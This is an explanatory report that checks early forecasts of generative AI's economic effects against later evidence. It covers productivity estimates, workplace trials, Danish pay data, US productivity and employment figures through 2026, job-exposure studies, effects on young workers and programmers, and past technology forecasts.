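The most quoted forecast came from a March 2023 report by the investment bank Goldman Sachs, in which Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues estimated that generative AI could eventually raise world output by 7%, or almost $7 trillion a year. They also thought it could raise annual growth in American labour productivity (output per hour worked) by just under 1.5 percentage points for ten years, roughly doubling the recent rate of about 1.5%. After a decade, an extra 1.5 points a year would leave productivity about 16% higher than it would otherwise have been.

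To reach their estimate, Hatzius and colleagues used a database of the tasks in more than 900 occupations. They judged that generative AI could do 13 of the database's 39 kinds of work activity, up to a moderate level of difficulty, such as working out the interest cost of financing a new building. On this basis, AI could automate about a quarter of American work. They then assumed that it would fully displace about 7% of workers, most of whom would find slightly less productive jobs. They also assumed that many of the remaining workers would become more productive at the rate seen in five earlier studies of firms that used AI, whose estimates ranged from 1.7 to 6.8 percentage points a year. All five studies came out before ChatGPT and concerned older kinds of AI, which Hatzius and colleagues acknowledged made it hard to extrapolate from them.

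Their result depends heavily on its assumptions. The boost would be 0.3 points a year if AI could manage only tasks as easy as skimming a short article for its main point, and 2.9 points if it could analyse the cost of medical care in every American hospital. Spreading the same gains over 30 years instead of ten would cut the yearly figure to a third.

People who repeated the forecast often left out when the ten years begin. Hatzius and colleagues counted from the point when about half of businesses have adopted generative AI, but Goldman Sachs' public summary, *Generative AI could raise global GDP by 7 percent*, mentions only "a 10-year period". The bank also considered the result too uncertain to include in its baseline economic forecasts. The two headline numbers are hard to reconcile. Hatzius and colleagues estimated a boost to productivity growth of 1.4 percentage points a year across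 the countries they covered, which compounds to about 15% in ten years, about twice the 7% they gave for world output. They didn't explain the difference, though slower adoption in poorer countries may account for some of it.

In June 2023 the consultancy McKinsey published *The economic potential of generative AI*, which estimates that 63 business uses could together add $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year to the world economy, or around 3 or 4% of it. The estimate assumes that businesses everywhere adopt all 63 uses but sets no date for this, so no outcome could prove it wrong. The National (2023), a newspaper in Abu Dhabi, described the sum as corporate profits, but McKinsey wrote of economic value, some of which would presumably reach customers as lower prices.

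McKinsey also made a forecast with an end date, which is much more modest and quoted far less often. It expected generative AI to add 0.1% to 0.6% a year to labour productivity through 2040, which compounds to between 2% and 11% over 17 years. A larger range in the same report, 0.5 to 3.4 points a year, covers generative AI together with every other technology that automates work.

Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek (2023) were more enthusiastic in *Machines of mind*. One of them had used ChatGPT to do a week's research in a morning, and they expected millions of knowledge workers to see similar changes "within a few years, if not sooner". They found Goldman's 7% estimate reasonable. They also thought AI would speed up invention, which would eventually matter more than doing today's work faster. If productivity grows by 2% a year and AI makes the people responsible for that growth 20% more productive,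 growth rises to 2.4%. The change would be hard to notice in a single year, but after ten years the economy would be about 4% larger than otherwise.

The three economists expected a delay, because firms have to spend time and money on training and reorganisation before they benefit from a new technology. Measured productivity can even fall at first, a pattern known as the productivity J-curve. The economists also warned that official statistics would miss part of the gain. Statisticians sometimes assume that the output of knowledge work rises in proportion to hours worked, which rules out any measured productivity growth. Both points are sound, but they make the forecast harder to refute. If the national figures stay flat, the gains may be delayed, unmeasured or nonexistent.

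Paul Krugman, a Nobel laureate in economics who was then a *New York Times* columnist, called ChatGPT and its successors "probably an economic story for the 2030s, not for the next few years" in a column reprinted as the Oman Observer's *AI may change everything, but probably not too quickly* (2023). He expected a delay because electric motors and computers had taken a long time to raise productivity. Business Insider quotes a sentence missing from the reprint, in which Krugman wrote that language models "in their current form" probably shouldn't have a large effect on projections for the next decade. The words "in their current form" matter because the models improved enormously over the following three years.

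Other economists were hopeful but imprecise. *The impact of artificial intelligence on growth and employment*, by Ilzetzki and Jain, reports a May 2023 survey of a European panel in which most members thought AI was likely to raise world growth to between 4% and 6% a year over the next decade. Growth had averaged 4% over the previous few decades, so the bottom of that range would mean no change.

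### Where the forecasts part ways

The direct effect of AI on an economy is roughly the share of all work tasks for which firms will use AI, multiplied by the saving in labour costs on each of those tasks and by labour's share of total costs. The result is how much more the economy can produce with the same workers and equipment.

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, published in 2024, slightly after the early predictions, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology economist Daron Acemoglu took about 20% of tasks to be exposed, meaning that a model could do them or speed them up. He assumed that using AI would be profitable within ten years for 23% of those tasks, and he averaged the results of two early trials to get a saving of 27% per task. The table compares his inputs with a more optimistic set. That set puts exposure at 60%, the low end of McKinsey's estimate of how much of employees'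 time existing technology, including generative AI, could automate. Its 50% for the share of exposed tasks where AI is profitable is a guess, and its 40% saving per task is the time saved in a well-known writing trial.

| Input | Acemoglu | More optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI could do or speed up | 19.9% | 60% |
| Share of those where using AI pays within ten years | 23% | 50% |
| Labour costs saved per task | 27% | 40% |
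| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 53.5% |
| Total gain after ten years | 0.66% | 6.4% |

Acemoglu considered even 0.66% too high because the early trials had tested tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear right answer. After allowing for harder tasks, he lowered the estimate to 0.53%. Both figures are increases in total factor productivity, the part of output that extra hours and equipment don't explain. He expected GDP to rise by more, about 1%, because firms would also invest more.

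*Machines of mind* makes a similar calculation but gets a much larger result. If AI makes cognitive workers 30% more productive, and cognitive work is 60% of the economy, output rises by 18% over "a decade or two". That is 27 times Acemoglu's figure, mainly because it assumes AI affects 60% of work, while he assumes under 5%. Most of the remaining gap comes from labour's share of income. Baily and colleagues measured the 60% by wages but treated it as a share of the whole economy. If it is a share of wages only, their estimate falls to about 10%. Almost none of the gap comes from how much AI helps with a given task, since someone who is 30% more productive needs about 23% less time for the same work, a slightly smaller saving than Acemoglu's 27%.

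Goldman's economists and Acemoglu also made similar estimates of the share of tasks the models could do, a quarter and a fifth respectively. They disagreed about how much of that work firms would find worth automating. Acemoglu's estimate of that share, 23%, is probably the weakest number in his calculation. It comes from a study of computer vision, where a firm often has to pay for a custom system to automate a task. A chatbot subscription costs a few dollars a month and works for many tasks. Setting the share to 100% would raise his result to 2.9%, still far below the 16% that Goldman's figure implies.

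There is already some evidence that Acemoglu's estimate of the share of tasks affected by AI was too low. Most forecasters on the LEAP panel had expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%, according to Todd. Acemoglu's inputs imply 4.6% after ten years. The 5.7% and 4.6% figures are not directly comparable, because people can use AI on a task without saving the 27% of its cost that Acemoglu assumed, or anything at all. But if AI did save that much on 5.7% of work, the economy would already have gained about 0.8%.

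The multiplication leaves out new products, new kinds of work and faster invention, so it can't settle the argument about long-run growth. Acemoglu didn't expect much from these within ten years, while Baily and colleagues expected most of the eventual benefit to come from them.

### What the trials measured

In early 2023, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, then doctoral students at MIT, ran one of the first trials. They gave about 450 professionals short writing tasks from their own field, such as press releases and delicate emails, and let a randomly chosen half use ChatGPT. That half took 40% less time, and evaluators who didn't know which texts involved ChatGPT rated their work 18% higher. The weaker writers gained most. *Machines of mind* describes the result as writing twice as fast, but 40% less time is about 1.7 times as fast.

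Programmers seemed to gain even more. Researchers from Microsoft, its subsidiary GitHub and MIT hired 95 freelance programmers to write a simple web server, and gave about half of them GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as the programmer types. The Copilot group took 71 minutes on average and the others took 161, a saving of 56%. Because the trial was small, the true saving could plausibly have been anywhere from 21% to 89%. GitHub also sells Copilot, and writing a small program from scratch is probably the kind of task that suits such a tool best.

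Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied customer support staff at a software company over months of ordinary work. The company gradually gave its support staff of more than 5,000 a program that suggested replies during chats with customers, which let the researchers compare staff who had the program with staff who were still waiting for it. Staff with the program resolved 14% more problems per hour. The least experienced gained over 30%, and the most experienced gained very little. Baily and colleagues suggest that the program passed on what good staff had learned on the job. This study is better evidence than an hour's exercise, though it covers only one company.

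All three studies found effects in the same direction, so METR's July 2025 result was a surprise. METR, a California nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, recruited 16 experienced programmers who maintain large open-source projects. They had worked on those projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI. They spent time writing instructions, waiting for answers and checking code, and they rejected more than half of what the models produced.

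METR also asked for forecasts of how much time AI would save. The programmers expected 24%, economists 39% and machine learning researchers 38%, so both groups of experts were further off than the programmers. Afterwards, the programmers still believed that AI had saved them 20%. This is a serious problem for surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them, because the programmers had just done the tasks and knew their own projects thoroughly, yet didn't notice that AI had slowed them down.

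The first trial found a slowdown with the AI tools of early 2025. METR began a larger trial that August and reported on it in February 2026. Programmers who had been in the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. METR thought both figures probably understated the benefit, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and others held back the tasks where they expected AI to help most. METR decided to redesign the experiment.

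### Pay and hours in Denmark

Even a well-run trial can't show whether faster work changes what people earn or how long they work. Denmark is a good place to study this because its government records everyone's pay and hours. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked those records to a survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces about their use of chatbots. They chose eleven occupations in which chatbots looked useful, including accountants, software developers, journalists and teachers.

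By the end of 2024, chatbots had made no measurable difference to pay or hours in any of the eleven occupations studied, and the data ruled out an average effect of more than about 1%. Users reported saving about 3% of their working time, far less than in the trials, and only 3% to 7% of that saving had turned into higher pay.

The study is strong evidence about pay and hours but much weaker evidence about output. If workers get more done in the same hours for the same salary, their productivity rises but records of their pay and hours don't change. The 3% figure is also the workers' own estimate, and the METR result gives reason to distrust such estimates. The data also end before the improvement in programming tools that METR measured in its second trial.

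Still, the Danish results are hard to reconcile with what *Machines of mind* predicted for individual workers. Two years after ChatGPT's release, a typical user in a well-suited occupation was saving a little over an hour in a 37-hour week. The economist who did a week's work in a morning was either unusually good at using ChatGPT or using it on a morning when it helped a great deal. "Within a few years" could include 2026, and some programmers may have reached gains of that size by then, but the prediction was early for most knowledge workers.

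### The national figures in 2026

American output per hour rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The long-run average is about 2%, according to The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, calculated that growth has also averaged 2.1% a year since the end of 2019, as 冯 (2026) reports in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗*. ChatGPT was released nearly three years into that period.

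Productivity growth can look more dramatic over shorter periods. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports the latest quarter's growth at an annual rate. If productivity grew by 2.1% over the whole year, it grew at an annual rate of only about 1.6% in the other three quarters. Extrapolating from those three would have suggested that AI was having no effect, while extrapolating from the latest would suggest a boom.

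Brynjolfsson thinks a boom has started. In February 2026 he argued that productivity growth had doubled in 2025 and that the economy was entering the "harvest phase" of the J-curve (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). An early estimate in The Nightly put 2025 growth at only about 1.9%.

Even if growth has picked up, AI may not be the cause. Output per hour can rise temporarily when strong demand leads firms to work their existing staff and machines harder. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adjusts for this and finds no technology boom left. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by four Federal Reserve economists (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), concludes that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far and that the recent pickup probably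 had causes older than generative AI. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told 冯 that total factor productivity had fallen in 2026.

Furman takes a position between these. He told 冯 in July that AI had perhaps added half a percentage point in total to productivity since 2019. In November, Furman (2026) wrote in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that signs of higher productivity are visible "if you squint", but are "debatable and not large".

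Furman found a clearer effect on demand. He used the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy to estimate how much companies' heavy spending on data centres had added to GDP. The estimate was only about 0.3%, because most of the money went on imported equipment, which adds to other countries' output. It rose to about 0.6% when he included the extra consumer spending that came from rising share prices. Furman noted that these figures came from one model, and warned that much of the growth could disappear if share prices fell.

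The Nightly cites another of Furman's estimates, that data centres and related spending made up roughly 90% of American GDP growth in the first half of 2025. This is higher than the 0.3% would suggest because it adds up the categories of spending that grew, without allowing for imports or for what the economy would have done otherwise. With less demand from data centres, for example, interest rates would have been lower and people would have built more houses. The 0.3% is a better measure of how much richer AI has made the country, but it still reflects spending on building AI systems, and would be much the same if the systems turned out to be useless.

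In the autumn of 2023, Goldman's economists also forecast that AI would add no more than 0.1 points a year to American growth before 2027, according to The National. Furman's half a point is a little under 0.1 points a year if it is spread over the whole period since 2019, and about 0.15 if all of it came after ChatGPT. The forecast was therefore about right for productivity, or slightly low. It attracted far less attention than the bank's 7% forecast, although it specified a date.

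### From a faster task to a richer country

A large time saving on one task may raise national output only slightly, even when the saving is measured accurately. In a hypothetical example, an employee spends ten hours on a report, including four hours of writing. A model cuts the writing time by 40%, as in Noy and Zhang's trial, which saves 1.6 hours, or 16% of the work on the report. If such reports take up a quarter of the employee's week, the saving is 4% of the week. If one employee in three uses the model this way, the saving is 1.3% of all working time. If half of the time saved goes into work that customers pay for, output rises by about 0.7%.

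Bottlenecks can also limit the gain from faster work. A programmer who writes code twice as fast doesn't deliver twice as much software if a colleague still has to review every change, and the queue for review may get longer. The customer support staff didn't have to wait for a review and could go straight to the next customer, which may be part of why their gain showed up so clearly in the company's own figures.

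Productivity effects also differ between firms, and Furman described three groups to 冯. Some firms have hired people to work out how to use AI, without results so far, so their output per hour has fallen. Most firms have barely started using it. Perhaps 10% have found uses that make them much more productive. If those firms became 10% more productive and another 20% of firms became 3% less productive, the average gain across firms of equal size would be only 0.4%. Furman is optimistic because the firms that are now losing productivity should eventually learn what the successful ones know, even if the models never improve again.

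*The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), describes how a technology usually becomes better and cheaper first, then attracts investment and wide adoption, and only then measurably raises national productivity. A forecaster who saw how good GPT-4 was in March 2023 was seeing the start of this process and could infer little from it about how long the rest would take.

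### Forecasts that are still open

Goldman Sachs' best-known forecast, that AI would add 1.5 percentage points a year to American growth, covers a ten-year period that has not started. Hatzius and colleagues meant the period to begin once half of firms used AI, but only about a quarter of American firms reported using it in October 2026. The forecast can't be proved wrong before the late 2030s, and if adoption stalls at 40% it can never be tested. *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027*, a later Goldman Sachs paper by the same two economists who wrote the 2023 analysis, is easier to check. It predicts that AI will be adding 0.4 points a year to American growth by 2034, a little over a quarter of the earlier figure.

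Acemoglu's ten-year forecast ends in 2034. If Furman's estimate of half a percentage point is correct and the gain lasts, the economy has already had most of the gain Acemoglu expected over the whole decade, and his forecast will probably prove too low. But Furman's estimate is a rough guess about an effect too small to observe directly. So far, Furman's figure is near the bottom of McKinsey's range, which extends to 2040.

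Testing these forecasts against national figures will be slow because productivity growth varies so much from year to year. Suppose that it typically strays from its trend by one percentage point in any year. The average over *n* years is then uncertain by about 1/√*n* points. If economists count a boost as detected only when it is twice that uncertainty, they need about two years of data to detect a boost of 1.5 points but 25 years to detect one of 0.4. Acemoglu's forecast, which amounts to less than 0.1 points a year, is too small to detect this way. The figures can already rule out a boost as large as Goldman's 1.5 points starting soon after ChatGPT's release. Hatzius and colleagues never said that it would start so soon, though many people who quoted them seem to have expected it.

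Krugman was right about "the next few years", and it is too early to judge his remark about the 2030s. He was no more confident in June 2026, when he wrote in *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation* that AI is certainly not a passing fad but that nobody knows how it will affect the economy (Krugman 2026). Martin Baily, who co-wrote *Machines of mind*, remains hopeful. That same month, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) concluded that there was "suggestive evidence" that generative AI will raise productivity growth. Furman expects growth to settle at about 2.5% a year, up from 1.5%, which is far below the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for. That extra percentage point a year is much closer to Goldman's 2023 estimate than to Acemoglu's.

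## Jobs

The Goldman Sachs report that forecast a 7% rise in world output also gave a figure of 300 million jobs, which several news outlets reported as a forecast of job losses. The figure measured exposure, or how much of people's work a model could do, and an exposed job may survive for decades. By December 2026, American unemployment was still low, and companies had attributed few layoffs to AI. The clearest sign of trouble was weaker hiring of young people in some exposed occupations, including programming.

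### How researchers rated the tasks

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), the best-known exposure study, came out in the same month. It rated 19,265 tasks from the database of occupations that Goldman's economists also used, based on whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering its quality. Raters could answer no, yes with a chatbot alone, or yes but only with extra software built around the model, such as a legal research tool that looks up real cases. The main measure gives tasks that need extra software half weight, because somebody has to pay for the software first.

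If a chatbot could halve the time spent on two of a job's ten equally important tasks, and extra software could do the same for another four, the job's exposure is 20% with a chatbot alone, 60% if the software tasks count fully, and 40% on the main measure, which counts them at half. On the main measure, about 80% of American workers had jobs with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% had jobs with at least half exposed. Only 3% of workers had more than half their tasks exposed to a chatbot alone, but 49% had at least half exposed when the software tasks counted fully.

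The human raters were the researchers and people who had reviewed model answers for OpenAI, where three of the four researchers worked. They knew the models well but not most of the occupations. GPT-4 also rated the tasks, and it agreed with the human raters 81% of the time about whether a chatbot alone was enough. Each side gave this label to only about 15% of tasks, and random labeling at those rates would have produced about 75% agreement. The ratings matched better when extra software also counted. Some results still looked odd, such as the fairly high exposure of barbers.

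Eloundou and colleagues found that better-paid jobs were generally more exposed to AI, and that programming and writing were the skills most closely associated with exposure. They did not try to separate jobs that AI would make easier from jobs it would eliminate, or forecast how quickly firms would adopt it, so their study can't be right or wrong about job losses.

### Where the 300 million came from

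Hatzius and colleagues began with their estimate that AI could do a quarter of American work. They adjusted it for the mix of industries in other countries, assumed AI would have no effect on farming in poorer ones, and concluded that it could do 18% of the world's work, or "the equivalent of" 300 million full-time jobs. The total is a sum of fractions of jobs, so four people who could each hand a quarter of their tasks to a model count as one full-time job, even if all four stay employed.

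The same report contains a much smaller estimate of how many jobs AI would replace. "For illustration", it assumes that AI would probably replace people in jobs with at least half their tasks exposed, and would help people in jobs with 10 to 49% exposed. This puts 7% of American workers in the first group and 63% in the second, and leaves 30% unaffected. If the ratio of replaced jobs to exposed work were the same worldwide, 300 million exposed jobs would mean about 84 million replaced ones. That figure depends on the 50% threshold, which is arbitrary. A firm could merge three jobs into two when only a third of the work is exposed, or keep a job that is 70% exposed because somebody has to deal with the client.

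News reports changed the claim to varying degrees. CTV News' *300 million jobs could be affected by latest wave of AI* stayed close to the original. Silicon Republic's *Generative AI could replace 300m jobs, Goldman Sachs predicts* presented exposure as replacement, and its text said the jobs could be "lost". SHRM's *300 Million Jobs on AI Chopping Block?* (2023), written for human resources managers three days after the report, said Goldman's economists predicted that the jobs "could be eliminated". Its text, but not its headline, mentioned that new jobs had historically made up for those lost to automation.

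### IBM and the World Economic Forum

Arvind Krishna, the chief executive of IBM, told Bloomberg that the company expected to pause hiring for jobs that AI could do, as Ford (2023) reported in *IBM's CEO expects A.I. to be so good at back office work* on 1 May. About 26,000 IBM employees worked in human resources and other roles that didn't involve customers. Krishna thought AI and automation could easily replace 30% of them within five years, according to a version of the article in SCMP, a Hong Kong newspaper. That would be 7,800 jobs, or 3% of IBM's workforce. IBM replied that it had no "blanket" hiring pause in place, according to CRN's *IBM Explores AI, Automation To Replace Thousands Of Jobs*.

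IBM could reach Krishna's figure without laying anyone off. If it left about 7% of these posts unfilled each year as people quit or retired, 30% would be gone after five years. Krishna also said that IBM's trials had reduced the number of people doing one kind of personnel work from 700 to fewer than 50, according to Fortune (2023). IBM sells AI to other companies, so it had a reason to publicise that result. Even if all 650 posts disappeared, they would make up a twelfth of the 7,800. The prediction can't be settled yet because its deadline is May 2028.

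The World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2023*, published at about the same time, used a survey of large employers to forecast changes by 2027. Among the 673 million jobs its data covered, it forecast that 83 million would disappear and 69 million new ones would be created, a net loss of 14 million, or about 2%. People often quoted the 83 million alone, and many took it as a forecast about AI, although it also included the effects of slow growth, the move to clean energy and other changes. This forecast is also still open, and it will be hard to score even in 2028, because employment statistics count how many people have jobs but rarely record why a particular job was created or lost.

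### Low unemployment and few announced layoffs

American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026 (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*), only a few tenths of a point higher than when ChatGPT came out, so anyone who expected mass unemployment within four years was wrong. But the rate fell that month because people left the labour force, and people who aren't looking for work don't count as unemployed. The labour force had shrunk by a million in a year. If all of those people had stayed and failed to find jobs, the rate would have been about 4.6%. The real effect must be smaller, since many people leave to retire or for other reasons unconnected with AI.

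Companies attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, or about 5,000 a month, according to a Goldman Sachs count reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). American employers lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7 million people in an ordinary month, so the layoffs attributed to AI are about 0.3% of the total.

The count leaves out hiring freezes, vacancies that firms never advertise and teams that shrink as people leave, which is how IBM planned to make some of its cuts. It may also include layoffs that had other causes, because blaming AI sounds better to investors than admitting poor sales. The monthly numbers also vary widely. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas found that employers cited AI for 38,579 announced cuts in May 2026, about 40% of that month's total, but for only 1,265 in October.

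Goldman's economists have tried to include the jobs that never appear in announcements. In their model, AI's net drag as of June was about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries it affects, roughly twice the average number of announced layoffs. They also estimate that construction jobs connected with data centres are 319,000 above their normal trend, though those jobs will end when the buildings are finished.

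Workers' reports suggest many more job losses. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a survey of 1,250 American workers in which about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023. In a workforce of about 160 million, that would be nearly 5 million people, more than 20 times Goldman's count. But the 3% is fewer than 40 respondents, and if 1% of all respondents had incorrectly reported a loss, the true share could be a third lower. People also can't always tell why they lost a job. About 9% said AI had helped them get a promotion or otherwise advance.

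The effects Goldman sees are concentrated in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. In 2023, Hatzius and colleagues ranked office and administrative support as the most exposed, at 46% of work, followed by legal work at 44%. Computing and mathematical jobs were at 29%, below management and sales, and arts and design were at 26%, about the average. Their ranking therefore gave little warning about programmers or designers. The emphasis Eloundou and colleagues placed on programming and writing seems more accurate in hindsight. Office jobs may now be affected too, since *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that a Goldman memo from late October 2026 described the effects spreading to finance, telecommunications and administrative services.

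### The people firms didn't hire

Researchers at the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the group RAISE US looked for missing jobs instead of layoffs. They found that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if growth had continued at its 2005–19 pace. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) quotes the researchers' explanation that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place".

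This estimate depends heavily on the trend used, since there were about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, compared with the 33.4 million expected from the trend. If the trend overstated growth by a quarter of a percentage point a year since 2019, the gap would shrink by more than half a million jobs. The decline in white-collar employment since April 2023 is firmer evidence because it doesn't depend on a trend. About 700,000 white-collar jobs were lost, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million.

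The most detailed evidence about young workers comes from ADP, the largest American payroll company. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, tracked monthly employment and compared occupations more exposed to AI with less exposed ones, after allowing for changes that affected a whole firm. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the more exposed occupations fell by 16% relative to the others, while experienced workers' employment held steady. The losses were concentrated in occupations where AI does the work instead of helping a person do it, and the pattern also held outside technology firms.

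The economists revised the study in August 2026. 冷眸 (2026) reports in *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”* that, on a simpler measure, the gap for young workers had grown from about 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. The gap compares employment in exposed jobs with employment in other jobs, so it does not mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs. If employment in exposed jobs fell from 100 to 89 while employment in other jobs rose from 100 to 110, the gap would be 19%, and nearly half of it would come from growth in the other jobs. According to 冷眸, the economists also caution that the gap is smaller when they allow for education, that part of it had opened before generative AI was widely used, and that it is larger in ADP's data than in some national surveys.

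Two studies from September 2026 seem to disagree about recent graduates. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, found that initial employment fell by five percentage points among new graduates with the degrees most exposed to AI, and that their earnings fell by 13%. Larry Fink, the head of the investment company BlackRock, had worried that graduate unemployment would be the highest in years, but *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in the summer of 2026, compared either with earlier summers or with older graduates and young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but weren't counted as unemployed did not change the result.

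Both findings can be true. A computing graduate who takes a job in a shop is employed, so the unemployment rate doesn't change, but their earnings fall. The Census Bureau paper attributes part of the fall in earnings to graduates moving into lower-paying sectors. Fairlie and Wu also studied graduates in general, and an effect limited to a few degree subjects could be too small to show up in their data.

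In May 2025, after the period of the early predictions, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said AI could eliminate roughly half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3% to 8% below its recent average in the year to June 2026. None of the changes reported here comes close to the loss Amodei described, though his deadline is not until 2030.

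### The end of programming

Programming is the best test of these predictions, because models improved at it quickly and software companies adopted them early. In January 2023 Matt Welsh, a computer scientist who ran an AI start-up, published *The End of Programming* (Welsh, 2023) in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*. He predicted that trained AI systems would replace most software that people write, and that AI would write whatever simple programs were still needed. Slashdot's *AI-Powered Software Delivery Company Predicts 'The End of Programming'* quotes him as saying that the usual idea of writing a program "is headed for extinction". He gave no date. By May he had written in capitals, in his slides for the talk *Large language models and the end of programming* (Welsh, 2023), that computer science was "doomed".

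In a podcast interview in the summer of 2023, Emad Mostaque, then head of the image-generation company Stability AI, said there would be no programmers in five years.

The technology analyst Joe McKendrick replied to Welsh that the industry had heard such predictions before. Slashdot's *Analyst Mocks the Idea That It's 'The End of Programming' Again* lists several earlier tools that were supposed to automate programming or let ordinary users do it. This was a fair argument about jobs, but it was little guide to what the new models could do, much as Bryan Caplan's base rate had misled him about exams. Loukides (2023), in *Fearing the Wrong Thing*, thought programmers should fear only failing to switch to working with AI.

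AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI laboratories. Welsh was largely right that AI would write programs, at least at those companies, and it happened in less than four years. *Catching the Vibe of Vibe Coding*, a later article in Communications of the ACM, describes a style of programming in which people no longer write every line by hand. Welsh's bolder claim, that trained models would replace programs, has not come true. Models mostly produce ordinary code, which people can read, test and run without the model.

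The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to how many programmers a company needs. If a programmer used to spend 30% of the week writing code and AI now writes 90% of that code, AI saves at most 27% of the week. The number of jobs also depends on demand for software. If each piece of software takes 40% less labour, a company needs 40% fewer programmers to produce the same amount, but it needs just as many as before if it produces two thirds more.

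So far the effect has depended on age. In the ADP data, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20% from its late 2022 peak by 2025, while older developers fared much better. Lichtenberg reports that unemployment is now higher among young technology workers than among technology workers as a whole. This fits a change in tasks, since models now write the small, well-defined pieces of code that beginners used to get, but someone still has to judge the result. Loukides's advice has worked well for experienced programmers, but it doesn't much help people who can't get a first job.

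The five years in Mostaque's prediction end in 2028. The prediction may turn out to be partly right if "programmer" means someone who types code by hand, but if it means anyone whose job is making software, nearly the whole occupation would have to disappear in less than two years.

### Telling AI apart from interest rates and over-hiring

Young programmers might be struggling for reasons other than AI. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in 2022, which made it more expensive for companies to expand. Many companies, especially in technology, had also hired far more people during the pandemic than they turned out to need. The Burning Glass researchers name both as possible causes of the missing jobs, and CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* connects the weak hiring of late 2026 with high interest rates and inflation. Each cause should produce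 a different pattern in employment data.

| Cause | When hiring should weaken | Where it should weaken most |
|---|---|---|
| Interest rates | From 2022, until rates fall | Firms that rely on loans or investors, in most kinds of job |
| Over-hiring | From 2022, until staff numbers return to normal | Firms that grew fastest in the pandemic |
| AI | Later, and more as use spreads | Exposed jobs at firms that use AI |

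The timing makes it less likely that AI started the white-collar decline. The drop of 700,000 is measured from April 2023, and five months later fewer than 4% of American firms used AI to produce goods or services. But over-hiring doesn't easily explain why the gap for young workers kept growing until June 2026, when most companies had had more than three years to cut staff.

A fall in employment among young workers is weaker evidence of AI's impact than it seems, because a firm that stops hiring for any reason soon has fewer 22-year-olds, while its older employees already have their jobs. Comparing young workers in more and less exposed jobs at the same firm is more informative, since a general hiring freeze would affect both groups. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used this comparison to get their 16% estimate. In the 2026 revision, however, the results varied more with the choice of statistical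 model when they controlled for each firm's overall hiring.

Some of the gap may also reflect a weaker job market for graduates in general. Exposed jobs employ many graduates, and graduates have been finding jobs more slowly for decades. All4Ed (2026), an American education group, cites research from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland showing that this trend began before both the pandemic and AI.

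Better data would link each firm's use of AI to its payroll and follow both for several years. Researchers could then compare firms that adopted AI with similar firms that adopted it later but had the same borrowing costs and pandemic hiring. If AI is responsible, firms should start hiring fewer beginners for exposed jobs only after they adopt it. If interest rates fell sharply and companies went back to hiring young programmers while their use of AI kept rising, high interest rates would probably have been the main cause.

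## How earlier technology forecasts turned out

Many forecasts about language models can't be checked until the 2030s, but researchers have already graded several large sets of technology forecasts from the 1960s to the 1990s. Forecasts about computing did much better than the rest. The share counted as correct depends heavily on the grader's rules, so the percentages are hard to compare.

### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

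In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered "very likely" in the last third of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002), eight experts rated each forecast on a five-point scale. A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was at least "Okay", the second-best grade. About 45% met that standard, according to *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016).

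The experts gave some of their best ratings to the forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, the spread of computers through business, and satellite broadcasts to homes. The forecasts of human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were among the lowest rated. Albright also sorted the forecasts into nine fields. About 80% of those in computers and communication were correct, compared with about 50% or less in each of the other fields, which included transport and biotechnology.

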